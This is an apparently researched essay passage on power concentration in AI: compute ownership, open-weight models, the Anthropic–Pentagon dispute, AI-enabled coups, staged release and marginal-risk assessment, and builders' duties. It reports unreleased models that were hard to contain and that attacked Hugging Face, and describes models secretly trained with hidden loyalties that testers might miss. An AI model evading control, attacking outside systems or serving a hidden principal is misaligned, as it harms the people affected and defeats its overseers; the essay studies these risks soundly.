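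The ownership figures give a rough minimum for the index of concentration in AI chip ownership. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which contributes 625 points. The other four large owners had about 46% between them, which adds at least 529 points, the score for an even split. The index was therefore at least about 1,150, which is well short of monopoly. However, it covers the companies that own the machines, and a cloud company may rent them to dozens of model builders.

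### Open models, Chinese builders and falling prices

The prediction that everyone else would fall ever further behind has been less accurate. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined measure of ability. This gap is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Chinese companies build many of these models with far less money than their American rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese builders Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). On Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The top American model scored 1,503 there in 2026 and the top Chinese model scored 1,464, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). A 39-point lead is usually read to mean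 that users would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons.

The fall in prices is also hard to reconcile with strong market power. Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's ability cost about one-sixtieth as much in 2026 as such models had 45 months earlier, which means prices fell by about two-thirds a year. On one widely used index, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on 1 September 2026 and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in these comparisons, but it also reports results that favour closed models. For example, developers are less likely to get open models into finished products, and closed models keep a clear lead on professional work judged by experts.

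Cheap access to older capabilities does not guarantee cheap access to the newest ones, however. Prices can also rise again. In August 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek more than doubled the price of its model's output, the first increase Mozilla recorded among open models. Customers can limit the effect of such increases by running an open model on their own computers or buying access from another host, which they can't do with a closed model.

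The gap is wider for some dangerous abilities than for ability in general. In October 2026, the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in the summer. Epoch AI's general measure of the gap shows no clear trend, at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, although Semafor describes the gap as closing.

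With open models, too, a few builders decide whether to release the weights, and they can stop at any time. Whether they should release them depends on the risks of misuse as well as on competition. Governments can also intervene. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Models kept inside the company

These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test. A builder may keep a new model private for weeks or months to check it, to avoid helping competitors, or to use it for its own research. If the leading company's private model is six months ahead of its public one, an open model four months behind the public one is ten months behind the private one.

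Those extra months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. For closed models, this length has been doubling about every 5.5 months. The measured lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the closed models handle tasks about 1.7 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the leader also held back a model six months further ahead, the lag would be 10.4 months and the ratio about 3.7. The six months are an assumption, and open builders may also have unreleased models, which would narrow the difference.

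A company that keeps its most capable model unreleased has plenty of computing power to run it. About half of the computing power OpenAI used in 2025 went to research and training rather than serving customers. If the hidden model speeds up that research, the company's lead can grow without showing up in public tests. Customers would still benefit from competition among released models, so the market could look healthy while only a few hundred people had access to the most capable systems.

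### Universities and public computing

In 2021, academic researchers were losing access to large models and their training data. OpenAI did not release GPT-2's training data or GPT-3's parameters, and it let only selected people use GPT-3 through its own service. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that universities could learn a lot from small models, because many properties change predictably with size. But abilities such as in-context learning had appeared only in large models, so researchers without one couldn't study them. They could look for bias in a model somebody else had trained, but fixing it might require a different design, and testing a new design meant training large models from scratch.

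Open-weight models have since restored part of this access. A university with a single server can now run a model that scores about ten points below the best on the index Mozilla uses, and one with a single chip can run a model about 23 points below. Researchers at either university can examine and alter the model's parameters, which outsiders couldn't do with GPT-3. They still can't repeat the training, because it costs too much and the builders withhold the data.

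Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to pay for shared computing, as they had paid for the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider. Another idea was to combine the spare capacity of volunteers' computers, but the computers would have to exchange results constantly, and home internet connections are slow for that.

Public computing has produced at least one complete alternative. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its parameters, data and training code. Smaller projects have also reached people whom commercial developers neglect. For example, a broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them.

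Stanford HAI counts 85 AI supercomputers with public or part-public backing in China by 2025, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. These counts don't show how large the machines are or how much time researchers get on them. To give the public a frontier model of its own, a public project would need something like Anthropic's spending of $9.7 billion in half a year. A project with less money could still be useful, since many scientific questions concern how models work rather than which one is best.

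### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company has market power if it can raise prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers to rivals. Political power is the ability to decide what other people may do. A builder could face fierce competition on price and still influence how a government fights or polices, because it shapes what its model will and will not do. Governments also have political power over builders, through laws, contracts and threats.

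In 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over how the department could use Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

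The government then went beyond ending its contracts with Anthropic and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon gave itself at most 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

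Anthropic challenged the designations under separate laws in two courts, with opposite results. In California, a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI, and called the government's written justification "slim". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that a Pentagon official insisted on 3 September that the designation still stood.

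On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

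Neither court decided whether a company should be able to forbid the use of its model in autonomous weapons. The main issue in the California case was retaliation for speech, and in the Washington case it was whether the department had enough support for treating Claude as a security risk. When the same appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, MeriTalk reported.

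The government has a serious case. Elected officials answer to voters for decisions about war, whereas Anthropic's leaders do not. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an entity controlled by Anthropic's seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a trust with no financial interest can choose a majority of the board. The trust may restrain the founders, but citizens elect neither the founders nor the trustees. A builder that can change a model after selling it also has a kind of influence that a rifle maker lacks.

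Anthropic also has a strong case. Under "any lawful use", the limits depend on laws written before such models existed and on the government's own reading of them. Companies can normally decline a sale, and a department that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The blog Notice & Comment notes that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures. Banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic also pressured the company in a way that had little to do with keeping Claude out of military systems.

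The dispute suggests that Anthropic had limited market power over the Pentagon, which was willing to do without Claude. Still, one company's refusal would hardly matter to the military if there were fifty equally good builders. Because there are only a few, each has more influence over how the state uses AI, and a government that wants to control the technology has fewer companies to pressure.

### Seizing power with AI

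*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. Coups have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and they can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

Power could become concentrated in several ways. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. A senior employee at a company that builds models might secretly train one to serve the employee's interests, and governments might then adopt it without noticing its hidden loyalty. Or a few people might keep for themselves a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

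A small version of the first danger has already appeared in Mali, where one consultant used Claude to build the intelligence service's surveillance system. A team of engineers might have objected to removing the check for a court order, or told a journalist. Replacing an army would be a much larger step, and the consultant was working for people who already held power.

There are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is close. Software can't occupy a parliament unless somebody gives it control of weapons or persuades people to obey it. Rival builders are often only months behind, so plotters would have little time before others had similar tools, including tools for defence. However, the true gap may be larger than the public one, and even a few months might be enough to carry out a coup. Nobody has a sound estimate of the probability, because no comparable event has occurred.

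The proposed safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders test models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. Each has drawbacks. For example, wider access to a system that is good at hacking gives more people a chance to misuse it, and outside testers may miss a loyalty that a skilled insider has carefully hidden.

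Training models to refuse orders is also relevant to the dispute over Claude. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, and a military AI system that could never refuse would remove that protection. But somebody has to decide which orders the system will reject. If the builder decides, it has the control over design that the appeals court's majority accepted as a reason for concern. If the government decides instead, the safeguard may fail when the person attempting the coup is already in office.

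## Deciding whether to build and release a model

A builder also decides who gets its model. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the other three over the next nine months, an approach it called staged release.

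### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

The first version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI then released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company and four outside research groups used the time between releases.

OpenAI's staff watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which had died down by mid-May, but no sign of anyone writing the software to do it. They admitted they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

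Researchers at Cornell University showed people fake news stories hand-picked from GPT-2's output. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger versions scored about 75%, close to real New York Times articles. A later test without hand-picking found that going from the 774-million-parameter version to the largest made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. OpenAI therefore had less reason to hold back the largest version once the 774-million-parameter one was public.

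OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest version's text with about 95% accuracy. But detectors trained on a small version's output did worse on text from a larger one. This is a problem for staged release in general, because developers release a small model first to prepare for a larger one.

Meanwhile, a student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish the copy after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, OpenAI reasoned that withholding the full version would no longer stop a motivated attacker.

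It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found little misuse, but GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the testing had exposed some of the model's abilities and limits, "but by no means all".

### Between closed models and open weights

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) break a release into four choices: what to release, to whom, when and how. There are several options between keeping a model secret and letting anyone download it.

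| What the builder offers | What outsiders can do | What the builder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A paper only | Read how the model works | Control all use |
| Tests run on request | Propose a test and see the result | Refuse any test |
| Access through its own service | Send requests and receive answers | Monitor, filter and cut off users |
| Parameters on its own computers | Examine and retrain the model under supervision | Monitor and end access |
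| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Stop offering it, but not recall copies |

A builder can move down this table in steps and can also widen access from trusted colleagues to approved applicants to the public. Liang and colleagues want each step to depend on conditions, such as whether there has been enough time for analysis and whether the model has passed a safety test.

If a model's builder chooses the early testers, it may favour friendly ones, and testers may keep quiet about embarrassing results for fear of losing access. Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or government auditors choose the testers.

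Liang and colleagues worked out a version of this for research access. A researcher would send the board a two- to three-page proposal stating what access the project needs and how it would handle the risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the builder, would discuss it and make a recommendation. The builder would still decide, but everyone could see when it went against the board's advice.

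Such a board could embarrass a developer but could not overrule its decisions. The proposal also does not cover commercial launches, so a company could refuse every researcher access to its model and still sell it to millions of people.

### The 2021 case for release

Bommasani and colleagues thought in 2021 that the benefits of release outweighed the harms. Their argument has three premises:

- Governments and other powerful attackers can build a similar model themselves, so withholding one would not stop them.
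- People who can use a model but not build one will do comparatively limited harm, such as spam, abuse, fake reviews and cheating on tests.
- Outside auditing brings benefits that no closed test can match, because the few teams able to build these models cannot think of every use or every flaw.

The claim about powerful attackers was more plausible when a leading model cost a few million dollars to train. The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions. Some governments can afford that, but the Iranian units and the consultant for Mali's intelligence service in Anthropic's report used Claude instead of building their own model. An attacker who could build a model in three years still gains a lot by downloading one today.

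However, open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months in general ability. Powerful attackers can already download capable models, so withholding another of the same standard would barely limit what they can do. This is an argument for releasing models that are no better than those already public, but not for publishing the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The claim about weaker attackers has held up worst. It depended on the assumption that people without much skill or money could not do much damage with a model, but an AI agent can provide some of the skill they lack. Britain's cyber security agency has linked cheap open models to the rise in attacks since September 2026. Open image models have also let people with no technical training make fake nudes of their classmates.

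Solaiman and colleagues divided attackers into three levels: unskilled people, people with moderate programming skills, and well-resourced groups such as states. The middle group can run a model and build tools around it but cannot train one, so an open release may help them most. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) warns that open models are spreading among malicious non-state groups faster than policy has responded.

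According to the news summary *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and alter it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with open models, but developers do have less control over open models than closed ones.

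Weak attackers may still be limited when causing harm requires physical skill. In the laboratory trial with beginners, access to mid-2025 models did not clearly change how many finished the core tasks.

There is good evidence that outside auditing is valuable. Researchers could measure how detoxification damaged GPT-2's handling of African-American English only because they could alter the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes experiments on them impossible to repeat. The paper also lists benefits beyond auditing. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and people who disagree with a builder's idea of acceptable behaviour can change the model.

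But auditors don't always need a model's weights to be public. The UK's AI Security Institute learned a great deal from testing GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, though the weights weren't public. Bommasani and colleagues themselves suggested giving auditors deeper access through a builder's service. When auditors find a flaw in a closed model, the builder can fix it for every user at once, whereas old copies of an open model keep the flaw. The case for auditing supports giving many independent testers access more than it supports open weights.

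The four people who proposed a review board in 2022 had all contributed to the 2021 paper. By then they were warning that even if releasing every model was acceptable at the time, it might not be in the future.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Much of the argument about open models turns on what they add to dangers that already exist. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk if the weights are released − risk if they are not

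They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

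When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. In some, the researchers had shown that a model could do something harmful but had not checked whether a search engine could do it too. Kapoor and colleagues said that the studies were not enough to show an added risk, but did not say that they were wrong.

In their own assessments, they found the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model on one person's photographs, remove its safeguards and run it on a phone. They found the risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because such tools had existed for years and defenders used them too.

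That low rating rested on stated assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The faster, wider attacks of autumn 2026 put the second assumption in doubt.

### Phishing as an example

The steps work out as follows for a small-time fraudster who downloads a model to write personalised phishing emails.

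| Step | Spear phishing with an open model |
|---|---|
| Threat | One person researches victims and writes to each of them automatically |
| Existing risk | Phishing is common, and human experts can already write personalised emails |
| Existing defences | Spam filters, warnings on computers and phones, banks' checks on payments |
| Evidence of added risk | In one experiment, 54% clicked on AI-written emails and 12% on ordinary ones, but nobody measured losses |
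| Ease of defence | Filters can check the sender and the link as well as the wording |
| Uncertainty | Filters may miss more personalised emails, and the fraudster might have used a closed model anyway |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the fraudster sends 1,000 emails, filters stop 90% of them, and one click in 20 leads to a payment. If the 100 emails that get through were ordinary phishing emails, they would produce 12 clicks and 0.6 victims. If the model wrote them, they would produce 54 clicks and 2.7 victims. The open model therefore adds 2.1 victims compared with ordinary phishing.

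The open model adds fewer victims if the fraudster could have used a closed chatbot instead. A request for a friendly email about a conference looks innocent, so the chatbot might refuse only one request in five. The fraudster would then send 800 emails and find about 2.2 victims, and the open model would add only 0.5 more. If another open model of the same quality were already available, the new one would add none.

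So a builder could correctly report a marginal risk of 2.1, 0.5 or zero for the same model, and the figure means little unless the builder says what the model is being compared with. In this case, withholding one more model would achieve less than improving spam filters and payment checks, which also protect people against human fraudsters.

### How the US government used the idea

A presidential order required the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to report on open weights, and the agency published its report in July 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. It advised against restrictions at that time, but it wanted the government to collect evidence and left open the possibility of limiting access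 to later models.

The NTIA admitted that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). Scholars at Stanford HAI similarly advised the US AI Safety Institute that open release should continue unless there was evidence of marginal risk.

When evidence is this hard to get, whether a model is released depends largely on who has to produce it. If critics must first prove harm, they may have to wait until people have downloaded and used the model, when nobody can take it back. Requiring builders to prove safety first would prevent almost all releases, because no test can rule out every misuse. A builder can reduce the problem by offering a model through its own service for some months and watching how people misuse it before deciding whether to release the weights.

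Kapoor and colleagues also say their framework isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't compare risks with benefits, measure what people lose when a developer withholds a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### When small risks add up

A series of releases can each look harmless and still be dangerous together. Suppose each new open model raises the expected harm from some kind of attack by 7% over the one before. No single builder seems to be doing much damage, but after ten releases the harm has almost doubled:

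1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97

The usual comparison with "what is already available" hides this, because every release raises the level against which people judge the next one.

One reply is to keep the starting point fixed. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with situations other than the present, including hypothetical ones. An assessor could compare today's open models with a world in which developers had offered the same models only through their own services, and so measure the whole increase in risk.

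The step-by-step figure is the right one for the tenth builder, which can prevent only the last 7% by holding back, but a government deciding on a rule for all ten needs the total. The government should total the benefits in the same way and count any improvement in defences between releases, since better spam filters could cancel several small increases in phishing.

### When not to build

A builder can avoid the question of release by not building the model. Bommasani and colleagues stress that technology "is not like gravity" and that people choose what to make. A team might refuse only a particular application, because the people it affects object or because money or a change in policy would solve the problem better. It might also build only under certain conditions.

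The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people, can guide decisions about whether to build and release a model. Its principle of beneficence counts against a system that would do more harm than good. Its principle of respect for persons means that a community may turn down even a system that works well. For example, a school might prefer a human tutor to a more accurate program because it values human contact.

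The standard argument against refusing to build a model is that somebody else will build it anyway, and perhaps do it worse. If so, refusing achieves nothing and may do harm.

Bommasani and colleagues answer that it matters who builds the model. They cite the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a chemist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job, so he should accept if only the results count. Williams thought this reasoning left out something important, because the chemist's deepest commitments are his own and he can't treat them as one more factor to weigh.

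Integrity is a good reason for an engineer to turn down work she believes is wrong. Her refusal does less for the people the model might hurt, who will be no safer if a rival builds it a month later. A company also can't claim integrity as easily as a person can, since its employees and shareholders may have different commitments.

Builders influence one another, which is the stronger answer to the argument that "somebody else will do it." Bommasani and colleagues argue that if one company builds a dubious model and makes money from it, others come under pressure to follow. A company that goes ahead because it expects others to do so therefore makes it more likely that they will. Restraint can spread too. After OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did the same with their own text generator, and Hugging Face kept some of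 its models private.

But the students at Brown published their copy. Voluntary restraint fails once one capable group disagrees, and more groups become capable as costs fall. This is why Bommasani and colleagues call refusal a collective question as well as an individual one. In 2021 they noted that AI had no widely accepted professional oath, no regulator like the one that approves medicines in the United States, and no official ethics review like the one for medical research.

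### Models that builders hold back

According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, by November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some staff thought this could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

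One proposal is for companies to keep their strongest models for their own use and sell outsiders only products built with them, for example for science or business. Withholding a model directly addresses the risk of misuse by other people, which was OpenAI's main concern about GPT-2 in 2019. It helps much less if the model itself is hard to control.

"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training. The attack on Hugging Face supports the first point, because Mills reports that unreleased models carried it out against an outside company. Employees could also misuse an internal model, and thieves could steal it.

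Still, an internal model has fewer users, and the company can shut it down. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Because the people who described the models were anonymous, outsiders can't judge how serious the problems are.

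### Calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly controlled agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over enormous numbers of computers across the internet.

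In 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to show the dangers that researchers needed to study. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety work with current models could greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-part plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for others and has begun working with such evaluators.

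*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a law, including required risk assessments and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first. This repeats the "somebody else will build it" argument, but he also argues that a careful company can influence its rivals by starting a "race to the top". When job applicants choose the company for its safety practices, its rivals are pushed to adopt them. He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

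Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the overall risk is very hard to test, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors when he proposed slowing development. A limit that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. That is a reason to have someone else set the limit, but it isn't evidence that the danger is invented.

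On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Each time AI reached a new level of ability, builders would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going further. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. They want AI companies to agree on the limits together, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

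The two principles describe the limits as "evolving". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls this a fancy way of saying there are none. That is too harsh if the companies later agree on numbers and let an outsider check them. Otherwise, a company could raise its limit whenever it was about to reach it.

Slowing the leading companies also does not by itself slow the builders of open models. If the best closed models improved at half their present speed and open models kept theirs, a four-month gap would close in eight months. The real gap would probably close more slowly, since open builders learn much from the leaders. Amodei wants to keep American export controls, which restrict what foreign builders can buy, while seeking an agreement with China. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam,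 2026) argues that such controls can help only at the right points in the process. A builder can no longer control a model's weights after publishing them.

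## What builders owe after release

The people harmed by a released model are often far removed from those who could fix it. The harm may come from the training data, the model itself, another company's adaptation of it, or a user's actions.

### Tracing a biased hiring tool

A recruitment agency might have a language model score each CV out of ten and reject everyone below six. If a woman applies for a management job, scores five and receives a standard rejection email, nobody involved can see the whole problem.

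| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Her own rejection | Very little |
| The agency | All its applicants' scores | The prompt, the cut-off and the choice of model |
| The builder | Requests to its own service, but not who gets a job | The model and its training |

Suppose she complains and the agency investigates. Its staff take 200 old CVs from women, make a copy of each with a man's name, and have the model score both versions several times. The versions with men's names score 0.6 points higher on average (these numbers are invented). Since only the name differs, it must be responsible for the gap.

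The staff then look for the source of the bias. When they remove the phrase "a commanding leader" from their prompt, the gap falls to 0.4 points. A rival builder's model, given the same shortened prompt, shows a gap of only 0.1. About a third of the bias therefore seems to come from the agency's wording, and half from something particular to the first model. These shares are rough, because the phrase might have had a different effect on the rival model.

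The agency can't trace the bias much further. Learning whether it came from the pretraining text or from later training would require comparing versions of the model from different stages, and usually only the builder has those. The agency can solve its own problem by switching to the rival model, but every other customer keeps the biased one, and the builder may never learn why it lost a client.

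Many agencies would not even run the test, because it takes staff time and a bad result could become evidence against them in a discrimination case. The applicant can't run the test herself, because she has neither the prompt nor the other CVs.

### Duties proposed in 2021

The 2021 Stanford report on foundation models noted that application developers had no established way to pass complaints up to the model's builder. It proposed several duties to close this gap, the first being that builders should take greater care because of the scale at which their models are used. If a model badly misjudges one CV in 1,000, an agency with 10,000 applicants wrongs about ten people. If all the model's customers together process 100 million CVs, the same flaw affects 100,000 people, and only the builder can prevent all of those errors at once.

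Builders should also document their models, including the training data, the tests and the known weaknesses. With such documentation, the agency could have learned about the bias before it bought access. But Rao and colleagues found that most of the model cards on Hugging Face in 2024 had no section on risks.

Another proposal was to label adapted systems with the name of the model they are built on. Labels would let people add up complaints about systems that share a model. Three complaints about one agency's filter look like bad luck or resentment, but if 200 agencies use the same model and each receives three, the 600 complaints point to a common cause. Labels would also help attackers, who could try tricks that already work on the named model.

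The report also called for public channels where people could complain of harm, and for recourse, meaning a way to put things right. For the rejected applicant, recourse might be a fresh review by a person, since a correction to the model two years later would help other women but not her.

Weidinger and colleagues recommended reducing a harm at its source where possible. They also wanted measures elsewhere, because many harms have several causes and one organisation rarely controls them all. The agency could remove names from CVs before the model processes them. That would be quick and cheap, but the model might still infer an applicant's sex from a women's college or a career break. The builder could change how it trains the model, which takes longer but reaches every customer.

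Both groups left open how to divide responsibility when a builder and an application developer each contribute to a harm. The Stanford report suggested learning from other industries in which several companies help make one product. A car maker, for example, can recall a car because of a supplier's faulty airbag and then recover the cost from the supplier. This works because engineers can usually establish which part failed, whereas the agency's test could produce only rough shares of responsibility.

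### Acceptable use policies

Builders have concentrated mostly on one duty, stopping customers from misusing their models. An acceptable use policy is part of the contract or licence under which people use a model, so a builder can punish violations by limiting a user's requests or closing the account. A model card may also list unsuitable uses, but it isn't a contract, so nobody can enforce it.

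*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 builders and found 127 different prohibitions. Anthropic's policy included 69 of them, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates included six.

| Prohibited use | Policies that name it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
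| Discrimination | 21 |
| Child sexual abuse material and other harm to children | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

Klyman suggests that builders may worry more about their reputations than about the severity of harm, since more policies mention false information than child abuse. The counts are weak evidence for this because all 30 policies forbid illegal content, which already covers child sexual abuse material. False information is often legal, so a builder that wants to ban it has to say so. Better evidence of self-interest is that 22 of the policies forbid customers from building a competing service or training other models on the output.

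Builders write their usage policies alone and can change them at any time. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a line that had banned "military and warfare" uses. A large customer may negotiate its own terms, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic, but an individual user can only accept the policy or go elsewhere.

Broad rules can also forbid useful work. Meta's policy for Llama 2 banned using the model with heavy machinery in ways that risked injury, which might cover a robotics company that uses it to turn spoken instructions into commands. Several policies ban content about illegal drugs without an exception for charities that teach drug users how to avoid an overdose.

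A builder can look responsible with little effort by publishing a policy that it doesn't enforce. In 2024, ten of 14 builders disclosed something about how they enforced their rules, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave reasons for a penalty. Google disclosed that it had not yet taken any action under its policy for generative AI. It may have found no violations or dealt with them under other rules, but the lack of action is surprising given how many people use its models.

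Enforcement gets harder when another company sells access to the model. Amazon's cloud service offers models from at least seven builders whose policies differ widely. Amazon could build separate checks for each policy or apply the strictest rule to everyone, but Klyman found little evidence that such resellers do either.

The policies also shift responsibility to users, who may be poorly placed to bear it. Meta's Llama licences require users to cover Meta's costs if somebody sues over their use of the model. It is reasonable to hold people responsible for deliberately spreading material that encourages self-harm, but it makes much less sense to tell somebody in despair who turns to a chatbot for help that asking about self-harm broke the rules.

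### Monitoring and what it costs

To enforce a policy, a builder has to know what people do with its model. In 2024, OpenAI said it used automated classifiers to look for text that might break its rules, and that it could warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly sent such text. Human reviewers checked that the classifiers were working, and staff investigated unusual traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse.

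Serious misuse is rare, so even a good classifier mostly flags innocent people. Suppose ten conversations in a million involve serious misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag nine real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to read about 1,000 innocent people's private conversations to find the nine. Some of those people will be novelists or nurses, and others may be asking about an abusive partner.

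A builder can reduce the intrusion by looking for patterns first, such as many accounts that share a payment card, and reading the conversations only when a pattern is suspicious. It still has to store the conversations for a time, and thieves or governments may then try to get them. Klyman warns that close monitoring can lead to privacy breaches if the data is poorly protected.

Much of the public evidence about the use of language models for influence operations, fraud and surveillance comes from monitoring by Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish reports on operations they have stopped. These reports are valuable because other builders can look for the same methods and victims may learn what happened to them. However, the companies seldom say how many accounts they investigated or how often they were wrong.

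The reports would be much more useful if they regularly included figures on bans, appeals and successful appeals. Social media companies already publish such figures. A rise in bans could mean either more misuse or better detection, but a high rate of successful appeals would be clear evidence that a builder was banning the wrong people.

None of this would have caught the biased hiring filter. Each CV and score looked ordinary on its own, and the bias became visible only when the agency compared hundreds of pairs. Monitoring finds people who break the rules, but unintended harm more often comes to light through complaints or deliberate tests. A builder with an excellent misuse team but no good way to receive complaints therefore meets only part of its duty.

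### Downloaded models

When a model runs on somebody else's computer, the builder doesn't receive the requests, so it can't monitor them or close a user's account.

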